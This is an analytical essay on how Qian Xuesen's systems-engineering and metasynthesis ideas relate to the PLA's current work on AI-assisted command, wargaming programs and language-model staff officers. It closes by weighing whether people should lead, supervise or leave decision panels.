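| Where the options come from | The experts' hypotheses | Often the software |
| What the machine is for | Testing what people already suspect | Combining reports and recommending an action |
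| How it ends | Further rounds until the experts agree | The commander approves or changes the proposal |
| Time available | Days to months | Minutes to hours |

The PLA's current scheme nearly reverses Qian's order of work. Qian put the experts' judgement first and the model second. In the PLA's scheme, the commander may set the question, but the software usually produces the numbers next, and human judgement comes last, as a check.

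Another difference is that Qian used computers to bring more people into a decision, while Sun expects machines to shrink a unit's command group to a few key members connected to a large model in the rear. The machines would take over calculation, analysis and even routine planning. In PLA Daily (2023), Peng Hai, Liu Xiaoliang and Zhang Fulin likewise predicted that "intelligent staff officers" would replace today's large staffs. Sun writes that people still come first in the age of AI. Qian would have agreed, though he had a larger group of people in mind.

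This comparison concerns battlefield command, where Qian's cycle was always too slow and little of what was distinctive in his method remains. Staffs that plan campaigns or choose weapons in peacetime have time for repeated rounds of modelling and argument, and may well hold them.

### Where else the ideas could have come from

In 1938 Mao wrote that weapons are an important factor in war but that people, not things, decide it. Xia Chengxiao and Zhang Hongmei repeated this almost word for word in a March 2023 PLA Daily article on people's war. Mao's doctrine explains better than Qian's work does why PLA writers are so sure that people will remain more important than machines, because his doctrine does not depend on what machines can do. Sun's wording also recalls "the human factor first", a slogan that the defence minister Lin Biao promoted in 1960, when Sun was a young man. Lin died in disgrace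 in 1971, so an author who remembered the slogan would be unlikely to credit him.

But Mao was talking about soldiers' morale and popular support. His doctrine does not help much with deciding whether a commander should believe a computer's estimate that the main attack will come in the north.

Mao also wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun. This principle explains why PLA authors who recommend delegation keep adding that command must stay centralised, and why they want the final decision to rest with someone the Party can appoint and dismiss. It also gives the PLA a form of group decision-making older than Qian's. A unit's Party committee, which includes the commander and the political commissar, discusses major matters collectively. Its members serve because of their posts, not because they were chosen for knowing different things about the problem.

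Party control does not necessarily protect human judgement at lower levels of command. Kania suggested in a 2017 article that leaders who distrust their subordinates might come to rely on AI more than on their subordinates' judgement. The Party mainly wants its leaders to be able to overrule everyone else, and those leaders might welcome a machine in place of a brigade staff.

The PLA's vocabulary for fast decision-making comes much more from the United States than from Qian. Chinese authors borrow the observe-orient-decide-act cycle from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. According to Kania, they closely followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon's mid-2010s plan to stay ahead of its rivals through AI and robotics, including its "centaur" model of human-machine teams. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* classifies human roles as in, on or out of the loop, the usual American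 categories in arguments about autonomous weapons.

The proposals for assigning strikes automatically also have foreign models. Peng, Liu and Zhang discuss "mosaic warfare", a DARPA concept for combining many small units at short notice. They also mention a foreign army, presumably Ukraine's, whose units already accept strike tasks posted on a network. They wrote this two years before two air defence officers compared the same idea to ride-hailing.

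In his 1960 paper, Licklider proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs so that he could compare them. He also pointed out that if a commander had to hand a problem to a programmer and wait a week for the answer, the battle would be over before the planning had properly begun. Licklider therefore wanted a machine that could keep up with one person's thoughts, which is much closer to the PLA's "digital staff officer" than Qian's hall of experts is.

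The list of human and machine strengths is older still. In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on American air traffic control, judged machines better at speed, repetition and computation, and people better at improvising, recognising patterns and exercising judgement. The PLA Daily contributor who drew up a similar list in December 2026 moved pattern recognition to the machines' side but kept most of the rest. The contributor need not have read Fitts, because engineers had been repeating versions of that list for decades before Qian wrote about human-machine combination.

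The PLA took much of its staff system from Soviet advisers in the 1950s. In Soviet practice the commander made the decision personally, and the staff built the whole plan around it. The commander's decision, which the PLA calls *juexin*, or "resolve", has the same role in the question put to Qiu and colleagues' language model. A 1972 Soviet book by V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, which the US Air Force had translated, discussed how automation could support a commander's thinking without replacing it. The Soviet army is probably the most neglected of the sources that rival Qian, since Chinese officers had few reasons to acknowledge Soviet influence after the two countries fell out.

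Qian's influence best explains why PLA authors describe war as a particular type of system that nobody can fully calculate, and the explanation doesn't need any of these other sources.

### How systems engineering became a political phrase

Chinese leaders have used Qian's language since the 1980s, which makes his influence harder to trace. Zhao Ziyang, premier from 1980 and later the Party's general secretary, described reform as systems engineering when price changes were upsetting wages, budgets and factories. His successors kept the phrase. Zhao lost power in 1989 for opposing martial law, and Chinese authors have rarely been able to mention him approvingly since. Chinese accounts therefore leave out his part in spreading this language, while Qian's is easy to celebrate. In 1991, under Jiang Zemin, the state gave Qian a title for outstanding scientists that it had created for him.

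When Hu Jintao visited Qian in January 2008, he praised Qian's theory for dealing with complex problems as a whole and linked it to his own policy of balanced, "scientific" development.

Xi Jinping used the phrase "systems engineering" to justify a change in who held power. In November 2013 he told the Central Committee that deepening reform was complex systems engineering, beyond the ability of one or a few departments, so it needed higher-level leadership. The Party created a central leading group for reform, headed by Xi, and a similar group for military reform followed in 2014. Qian had argued similarly for an overall design department, saying that when the parts conflict, someone must have the authority to decide for the whole.

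A leading group of senior politicians is only partly like an overall design department. The design department earned its authority by calculating how each change would affect the missile. A leading group may commission calculations, but its authority comes from its members' rank. Xi's argument would also lose little if he had called reform a huge and complicated task instead of using the term "systems engineering", whereas Qian's 1978 article would make no sense without the concept.

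Part of the difficulty is translation. The Chinese word *gongcheng* means both "engineering" and "project". When an official calls rural schooling or flood control a "complex *xitong gongcheng*", a Chinese listener may hear only that it is a big job involving many departments, while the English "complex systems engineering" suggests that the official has a model.

PLA authors write in this political language, so an officer who calls something systems engineering may be referring to Qian, repeating Xi or using an everyday expression. The phrase alone isn't enough to tell which.

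### The case for real influence

The strongest argument for Qian's influence starts from the absence of citations to Qian. The American sociologist Robert Merton described how an idea can become so familiar that people stop naming its author, as when physicists use Newton's laws without citing the *Principia*. Qian persuaded the PLA to take up operations research and simulation, and within a few years it had new offices, courses and professional bodies for them. Someone who trained in those institutions in the 1990s would learn to treat war as something to model, without needing to know who had argued for it in 1979. Wang, Dou and colleagues cite a Chinese journal of military operations research twice, and Qian is partly responsible for a PLA university having such a journal to cite.

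Some of his ideas do circulate without his name. On the same PLA Daily page as the article on people's war, Lu Feng and Zhou Wen call hybrid war, which mixes military, economic and other pressure, a "complex open giant system". This is plainly Qian's "open complex giant system" with two words swapped. Officers copying the term from one of his papers would probably have kept the usual order, so the mistake suggests that the phrase has come into general use.

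Lu and Zhou's reasoning is also close to Qian's. They argue that commanders need "fuzzy" thinking to grasp the whole of such a war, and should use intelligent support systems to make tactical actions more precise. They add that commanders must combine image-based and abstract thinking, as Qian had urged in his science of thinking. This last point is weaker evidence of Qian's influence, because Mao had told a fellow poet in a 1965 letter that poetry needs image-based thinking, and the letter's publication after his death made the term famous.

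Qian's influence is probably greatest in slow decisions. The 2025 review covers a military system's requirements, design, modelling, evaluation and management. This resembles the work of the overall design department, even if the review's authors learned its current form from Americans. In a 2017 article, Kania also finds the PLA distinctive for approaching war as a science and using simulation and wargames to develop its theories, and expects this to make it more willing to experiment with AI. China's lack of recent wars must be part of the reason the PLA relies on these methods, since an army without combat experience has to learn in other ways, but the people and institutions behind the wargames owe a good deal to Qian.

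The counterargument is that the PLA would have adopted most of this without Qian. The US and Soviet armies were using operations research and computer simulation by the 1960s, and Qian was not their only advocate in China. His standing probably sped up the change, but any estimate of how many years it saved would be a guess.

Qian seems to have had a large influence on whether the PLA models war and a moderate one on how it plans its forces. His influence on how a commander shares a decision with an AI system looks small. That last judgement might change with evidence such as a command manual that requires a panel to challenge the software's forecast before the commander sees it, or a PLA author who explains the commander's role by starting from the 1990 paper.

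### How Chinese is the tradition?

Song and Lü argue that Qian's systems engineering combined three cultures (Chinese tradition, modern science and Marxism) and expresses China's "cultural confidence", a Xi-era slogan. Each of the three influences is worth checking separately.

The modern science came largely from abroad. Qian took his master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his doctorate under von Kármán, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and received an American security clearance as a Chinese citizen, according to an interview with the historian Zuoyue Wang (2021). Operations research, feedback control and the missile programme's network scheduling all came from abroad, as did the command post and the research seminar on which Qian modelled the hall.

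The exchange went both ways. Wiener taught in Beijing in 1935–36 and later picked that year as the point when he became an independent master of his craft. Von Kármán was a Hungarian who had made his name in Germany. People from several countries, including Qian, had assembled the body of knowledge loosely called "American."

The Marxist part is more substantial than it may look to a foreign reader. In 1943 Mao told Party officials to collect the scattered and unsystematic ideas of the masses, study them until they became systematic, take them back to the masses to test in action, and then begin again, in an endless spiral. With experts in place of the masses and a computer added, this is recognisably metasynthesis. It also matches the repeated rounds better than anything in cybernetics, where the correction comes from a measurement. Qian placed Marxist philosophy at the top of his classification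 of knowledge, and he had heard Mao's formula for decades. Replacing the masses with experts changes the politics of the method, though, since Mao's version at least claimed to begin with ordinary people.

The influence of older Chinese culture is the hardest to demonstrate. Qian named his later philosophy *dacheng zhihui*, roughly "the wisdom of great completion", using an expression Mencius had used to praise Confucius. Admirers connect his concern for the whole with traditional medicine and ancient waterworks. Chinese textbooks on operations research often tell the story of Tian Ji, who raced his worst horse against the king's best and lost so that he could win the other two races. The story illustrates the subject well, but nobody can show that it influenced the mathematics of the missile programme. These older sources seem to have supplied names and illustrations after the ideas had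 been developed.

Chinese authors and Western analysts of the PLA both have reasons to make the tradition sound more Chinese than it is. The Chinese state wants scientific self-reliance, so Chinese authors gain from presenting the tradition as home-grown. Western analysts gain from presenting a distinct way of thinking, with a single brilliant founder, that is new to their readers.

Qian and his colleagues combined these materials in China and gave them an institutional form. The overall design department may have owed something to foreign examples, but it grew out of a rocket failure in 1962. Combining expert panels, large models and repeated rounds to address problems the size of a national economy was also their own idea, though each element had foreign parallels. The deliberating panel is therefore the part that can most plausibly be called Chinese, but it is also the part least evident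 in current PLA writing about commanders and AI.

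## Does Qian's division of labour hold when machines can exercise judgement?

Qian gave qualitative judgement to people and calculation to machines partly because he thought computers lacked the kind of thinking that experts draw from experience. He also thought people and computers would do better together than either would alone. Both are empirical claims that better machines could prove wrong. But his rule that people decide the key points also reflects a view about who should answer for a decision. Testing a machine's ability cannot refute that view, because the person who should answer for a war may not be the one who forecasts it best.

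Qian and his co-authors did not separate ability from authority as reasons for people to lead. Their division of labour appears to rest on ability, but their 1990 paper also presented metasynthesis as a way to give democratic centralism a scientific basis. Under that principle, Party members discuss a question and then all obey the decision. This would remain a reason for people to lead however much computers improved, but it concerns authority and does not guarantee good decisions.

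Responsibility does depend on ability in one respect, because an officer who cannot follow a machine's reasoning, or has no time to reject its advice, is responsible for the decision only in name.

### What AlphaGo changed

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go was a good test of Qian's claim about thinking because strong players often choose a move by the shape of the stones and struggle to explain why. Qian would have called this image-based thinking. *从AlphaGo到平行智能* ("From AlphaGo to Parallel Intelligence", 2016), a Chinese commentary, quotes Atari founder Nolan Bushnell, who called Go the only game that needs both halves of the brain in balance.

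AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks. The policy network picked out a few promising moves. It was trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then on games against itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search looked many moves ahead, but mostly along lines that the networks rated highly. In the second game, AlphaGo played a winning move that it estimated a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing.

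The PLA usually studies foreign wars for lessons, but this time it studied AlphaGo's match. According to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, influential PLA strategists thought the match had shown that AI could be integral to command and decision-making. A Hoover Institution essay adds that AlphaGo raised worries about the apparent superiority of Western AI, which helped to prompt the Chinese government's strong support for the field. In June 2017, after AlphaGo had also beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie, Zhu Qichao, who directs a strategic studies centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote *AI and the next revolution in military defense*. Zhu (2017) asked what the victory meant for defence and what dangers would follow if armies used AI badly. That October, Xi Jinping told the Party congress to speed up the development of military "intelligentization".

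AlphaGo showed that computers are not limited to reasoning in explicit steps. Qian might not have been surprised, since he had encouraged Dai's student to model image-based thinking with neural networks in the 1990s. But AlphaGo's success did not settle whether a machine could exercise judgement in war. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and learn immediately who had won each game.

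The wargame designer Hu Xiaofeng and two colleagues addressed that gap in 2017. According to *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), they thought the hardest part of a wargame was imitating intelligent human behaviour, and that progress depended on getting machines to understand the battlefield situation. Qian had divided people and machines in much the same way, but Hu's group saw the division as an obstacle for engineers to overcome.

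### Programs that play wargames

Hsieh (2021) argued in *From Chess to Warfighting* that AI must prove itself in computer wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. Yin and colleagues work on AI wargame players at the Institute of Automation. The institute helped build the AMS seminar hall and now also builds programs that play without experts.

One of these programs, AlphaWar, learned from human games and from playing itself. In 2020 it passed a Turing test in matches against professional-level players, presumably meaning they could not reliably tell it from a person. The test measured how human its play looked, not how good it was. Other programs followed rules written by human players and reached a professional standard in particular scenarios.

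In a review finished in 2021, Yin and colleagues explain why wargames are harder than Go. A Go player makes about 150 decisions, while a wargame requires thousands, and terrain hides some enemy units. Plans can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version may keep relearning old strategies. The sides are unequal too. In some scenarios Red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, and a training method that treats both sides alike may prepare the weaker one less well.

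Chance makes learning harder still. Wargames settle each attack partly by dice, so the same attack may destroy a squad or do nothing, and a lost unit never returns. If one plan wins 55 per cent of games and another 50 per cent, a tester would need about 1,560 games with each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A computer can play that many, but only inside the simulator, which relies on tables people wrote to turn dice rolls into losses.

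In 2021 Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of chance and unequal sides. They found the rule-based programs rigid, and some of the learning programs had been shown to work only in small, evenly matched battles between a few armoured vehicles. They hoped one large model might learn to handle many scenarios, but nobody had settled what goal to train it on.

The PLA has since put more effort into wargaming. In December 2025 the Chinese news site Huanqiu carried a state television report that called 2025 the first year of large-scale wargame trials across the armed forces. Twenty units and academies had shown their games at a meeting in Henan, and that month's national contest included an event in which people and programs played together.

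Chang Chih-wei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (2026) gives the more alarming picture. Chang, a retired Taiwanese army colonel, writes that in a 2020 contest the PLA's War Skull system coordinated ships and aircraft in defence without human orders. Prophet, another system from the Institute of Automation, reportedly beat a team of experienced staff officers in 2017 and can estimate where hidden units are. Chang relies heavily on press reports and wants Taiwan's navy to prepare. Chang also warns that, without combat data, the PLA's programs may learn the quirks of a simulator rather than those of war, and that American export controls on chips may slow their training.

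Neither account includes recent scores for programs against officers in unequal scenarios, so it is unclear whether the obstacles of 2021 remain. AI has improved so much since then that some of them may have been overcome.

### Language models as staff officers

AlphaGo could only play Go, but a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, can attempt most of the expert panel's work in the metasynthesis cycle. When asked why a grain subsidy keeps rising, the leading models now routinely propose causes, write and run the equations, criticise the result and debate one another. These abilities challenge Qian's scheme more directly than AlphaGo did, because they cover the steps for which he thought people were indispensable.

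The command aids that Chinese researchers have published are designed to do much less. ChatBIT, described in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is meant to answer questions about military intelligence from public sources. A team that included AMS researchers built it by training Meta's LLaMA-13B model further on about 100,000 dialogues. It outscored Vicuna-13B, a similar general-purpose model, on measures that compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Such measures can miss differences that matter to an officer, because "the bridge is passable" and "the bridge is not passable" share almost every word.

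*Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual staff officer built at a university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same commission as the PLA. The team chose a small model with six billion parameters, partly because it could run on a closed network with modest hardware. In the test case, an earthquake, the commander gave the task aloud, the model picked out details such as the place and the people involved, and a person confirmed them. Smaller programs then found nearby rescue units and planned a route, and the system wrote a march plan.

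This is a single unscored case, and the team concedes that its training data were scarce and poor. The team repeatedly describes the work with Qian's term for metasynthesis, *zonghe jicheng*, but does not cite him. The phrase can also mean "integration", which is probably how the team used it.

Three members of that team, including Cui, also worked on the March 2026 paper in *Systems Engineering and Electronics* by Qiu and colleagues. It describes a language model for command and control, linked to other models, that turns intelligence reports into standard event records, links facts about units and places into a searchable network, drafts decision plans, and extracts positions and deployments for staff to draw on a map. The researchers demonstrated the design on an example task platform and compared it with older methods mainly by listing strengths and weaknesses. They knew of no effective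 older program for drafting plans, because staff officers wrote them by hand. They say their model quickly produces several options in the correct format, but that the plans are of limited practical use and may contain invented facts. The team submitted the paper in November 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

*A method for constructing a domain-specific large language model* gives a clearer measurement for a system that extracts structured information from reports of aircraft carrier air operations. Its designers used a more powerful online model to teach a smaller one that could run on board, then added a knowledge base, past cases and a step that checks each answer against evidence. The smaller model's average score rose from 13.3 to 18.4, which the designers describe as comparable to human experts. This is good evidence about the model's ability to read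 reports accurately, a much narrower skill than deciding what to do about them.

Some Chinese researchers also see the danger of relying on such models. *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations* (2024) concludes that models like ChatGPT could greatly improve a commander's intelligence picture, but that their limitations could lead to catastrophe.

Most of these aids take over clerical work, so they are weak evidence about whether a machine can replace an expert's judgement. The PLA may also have stronger systems that it does not describe in journals.

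### Sun Bohua's version of metasynthesis

The most direct attempt to update Qian's method is *From Metasynthesis to Emergent Engineering* (June 2026), by Sun Bohua, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the retired general Sun Bolin). The paper proposes a five-step loop in which language models do most of the work. Using this loop, the grain-price study could have gone as follows.

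| Step | Who does it | In the grain-price case |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals and first hypotheses | People | Cut the subsidy without making city families poorer |
| Build a model | AI agents | Describe the farmers, shops and families |
| Simulate | Many language-model agents | Each plays a farmer, shopkeeper or shopper |
| Find causes | Supervisors, who may be people or language models | Trace a run on the shops to a rumour |
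| Revise | Largely automatic | If the result misses the goals, change the model and simulate again |

The simulation step addresses Qian's complaint that modellers had to specify in advance how people would behave. A language model playing a shopper might start hoarding when it reads about a price rise, although nobody wrote a rule for hoarding. It might also copy how shoppers behave in fiction, so someone would have to compare its behaviour with that of real shoppers.

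The loop Sun Bohua describes has no such comparison. It ends when the simulated result meets the goals people set at the start. If the goal is a calm market and the simulated shoppers panic, the software could adjust the shoppers until they stay calm. Qian's panels also risked bending a model to fit an opinion, but they at least included people who might object.

The mathematics has problems too. Sun Bohua tries to explain why "1 + 1 + 1 > 3" by claiming that three independent sources of information, such as experts, data and models, together yield no more than the smallest of them holds, and that metasynthesis can exceed any one source's limit. Three separate coin tosses are a counterexample to the first claim. Each holds one bit of information, but the three results together hold three bits. No method can get more than three bits out of them, so this measure cannot support "1 + 1 + 1 >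 3".

Another difficulty is that the theorem Sun Bohua uses to get from individual agents to the whole society assumes that the agents depend only weakly on one another and that the system is ergodic. Ergodicity roughly means that one long history is a fair sample of all possible histories. But the preprint defines open complex giant systems as non-ergodic, and soldiers who run because their neighbours run break the assumption of weak dependence.

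The preprint reports no experiment. Sun Bohua calls the software a proof of concept that needs full implementation and large-scale testing, and acknowledges that two runs with the same settings may give different results. The newest of its five references dates from 2015, before large language models existed.

The preprint is more useful as evidence of how Qian's admirers are responding. Sun Bohua writes that metasynthesis is "no longer human-led with machine assistance" and makes people "goal setters and final arbiters", but presents this as the natural development of Qian's hall. Qian's principle was that people lead, so this is a large departure. Sun's account is technically consistent with Yu's claim that a problem machines can solve alone is not truly complex, because people still arbitrate, but they have much less to do.

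In civilian decision research, Kou, Tang and colleagues (2025) likewise describe large models as moving from generating language to becoming "decision partners". That role is more equal than the one Qian gave his computers, but less dominant than the one language models have in Sun Bohua's loop.

### A panel with four machine seats

There seems to be no published test of language models as members of a metasynthesis panel, so the example here is invented. An army wants to know how many trucks it needs to supply a brigade at the end of a mountain road through the winter. The panel consists of five officers and engineers, plus four copies of a language model.

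The brigade uses 300 tonnes a day. A truck carries 8 tonnes, the round trip takes two days, and 80 per cent of trucks are fit to drive at any time. The army therefore needs 300/8 × 2/0.8, or about 94 trucks.

Within minutes the model seats list dozens of things that might go wrong, and one of them writes a simulation. They find from weather records that snow closes the road on 30 per cent of days. If the trucks can make up the lost loads on open days, the army needs 94/0.7, or about 134 trucks.

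A transport officer then objects that a damaged bridge has been down to one lane since last winter. Convoys have to wait for each other, so the round trip takes three days, and the answer rises to about 201 trucks. The language model may know more than the officer about mountain roads in general, but nobody had entered the damage in the records it can read. If the army kept better records, the officer's advantage would shrink.

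The panel works much faster. An analyst might take two days to write and check the simulation, while a model can do it in minutes and run hundreds of variants. People still have to read the results, but the panel could get through several rounds in a day where Qian's would have needed weeks. The models can also cover medicine, weather and engine maintenance, so the panel doesn't have to wait for a specialist.

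The four model seats may make the same mistakes because the copies share their training. If a person's estimate of the number of trucks is typically off by 30 per cent, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of five people's estimates is typically off by about 18 per cent. The table shows the typical error of a simple average for models of different accuracy, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the copies' errors and 0.2 between a copy's errors and a person's.

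| Who estimates | Each model off by 30% | Each model off by 15% | Each model off by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Five people and four copies | 18.8% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Four copies | 28.9% | 14.4% | 9.6% |

If the model is no better than a person, four copies make the panel slightly worse, although a single copy would cut the error to 17.3 per cent. If the model is twice as accurate as a person, the mixed panel does best. If it is three times as accurate, the people's votes make the estimate worse. The chair could give the people less weight, but even ideal weights would only reduce the error from 9.6 to 9.4 per cent.

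The right number of human seats therefore depends on how accurate the models are and how similar their errors are. An army could estimate both from past exercises in which it knows how many trucks it needed. Using models from different companies should make the errors less similar, though companies train their models on much of the same text. The organiser should also collect every estimate before the discussion starts, so that no model just agrees with the general.

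Accountability is harder to restore. If the brigade runs out of fuel in January, the commander can hold the transport officer, but not a model, to account for a wrong figure. One remedy is to make a named person answer for each assumption a model contributes. That would use up some of the time the models saved, since the person would have to read each assumption before vouching for it.

### Should people lead, supervise or leave?

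The best argument that people should still lead holds even if machines are cleverer. The 201 trucks have to come from somewhere, and taking them from another brigade puts its soldiers at risk, so someone has to answer for the choice. Relying on one machine is also dangerous when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Chang recommends that Taiwan's navy create false heat, sound and electronic signals to mislead the PLA's programs, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool them all. People are easy to fool as well, but they tend to make different mistakes. The weakness of this position is that human leadership can become a formality when the machine frames the question, writes the options and recommends one.

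Sun Bohua argues that people should mostly supervise. The argument for this is that human attention is limited. If the models raise 200 objections to the supply plan, people who try to read them all will read them badly. They would do better to set the goals, fix the limits and examine the few objections that change the answer. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support* proposes a careful version of this for a carrier's flight deck. A language model suggests how to move, fuel and arm the aircraft. Separate tools then check the suggestion against safety rules, test for collisions and simulate the result before the final confirmation. This is safer than having one language model supervise another, because a collision test does not share the model's errors.

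Supervision suits a flight deck better than a campaign because a flight deck's safety rules are set beforehand. On Qian's panels, people often worked out what they wanted as they saw the results. A commander may set a goal of supplying a brigade, learn that it takes 201 trucks, and only then ask whether the brigade should be there. Supervisors who never build models may also lose the ability to recognise a bad one.

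The right-hand column of the table shows the case that the panel is obsolete, which is that adding people makes the answer worse once a machine is accurate enough. This has experimental support. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is evidence against Qian's claim that the combination beats either part, at least as a general rule.

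A defender can reply that those experiments mostly used tasks with known answers, whereas an army cannot fight enough wars to learn which column of the table applies to it. It could learn this for supply, maintenance and weather, where outcomes are known quickly, and hand those forecasts to machines first. An army could also replace the expert panel with one strong model and leave the commander in charge, which is roughly where the PLA's "digital staff officer" is heading. The commander would have a faster and perhaps better-informed adviser, but no panel of experts who might disagree with it.
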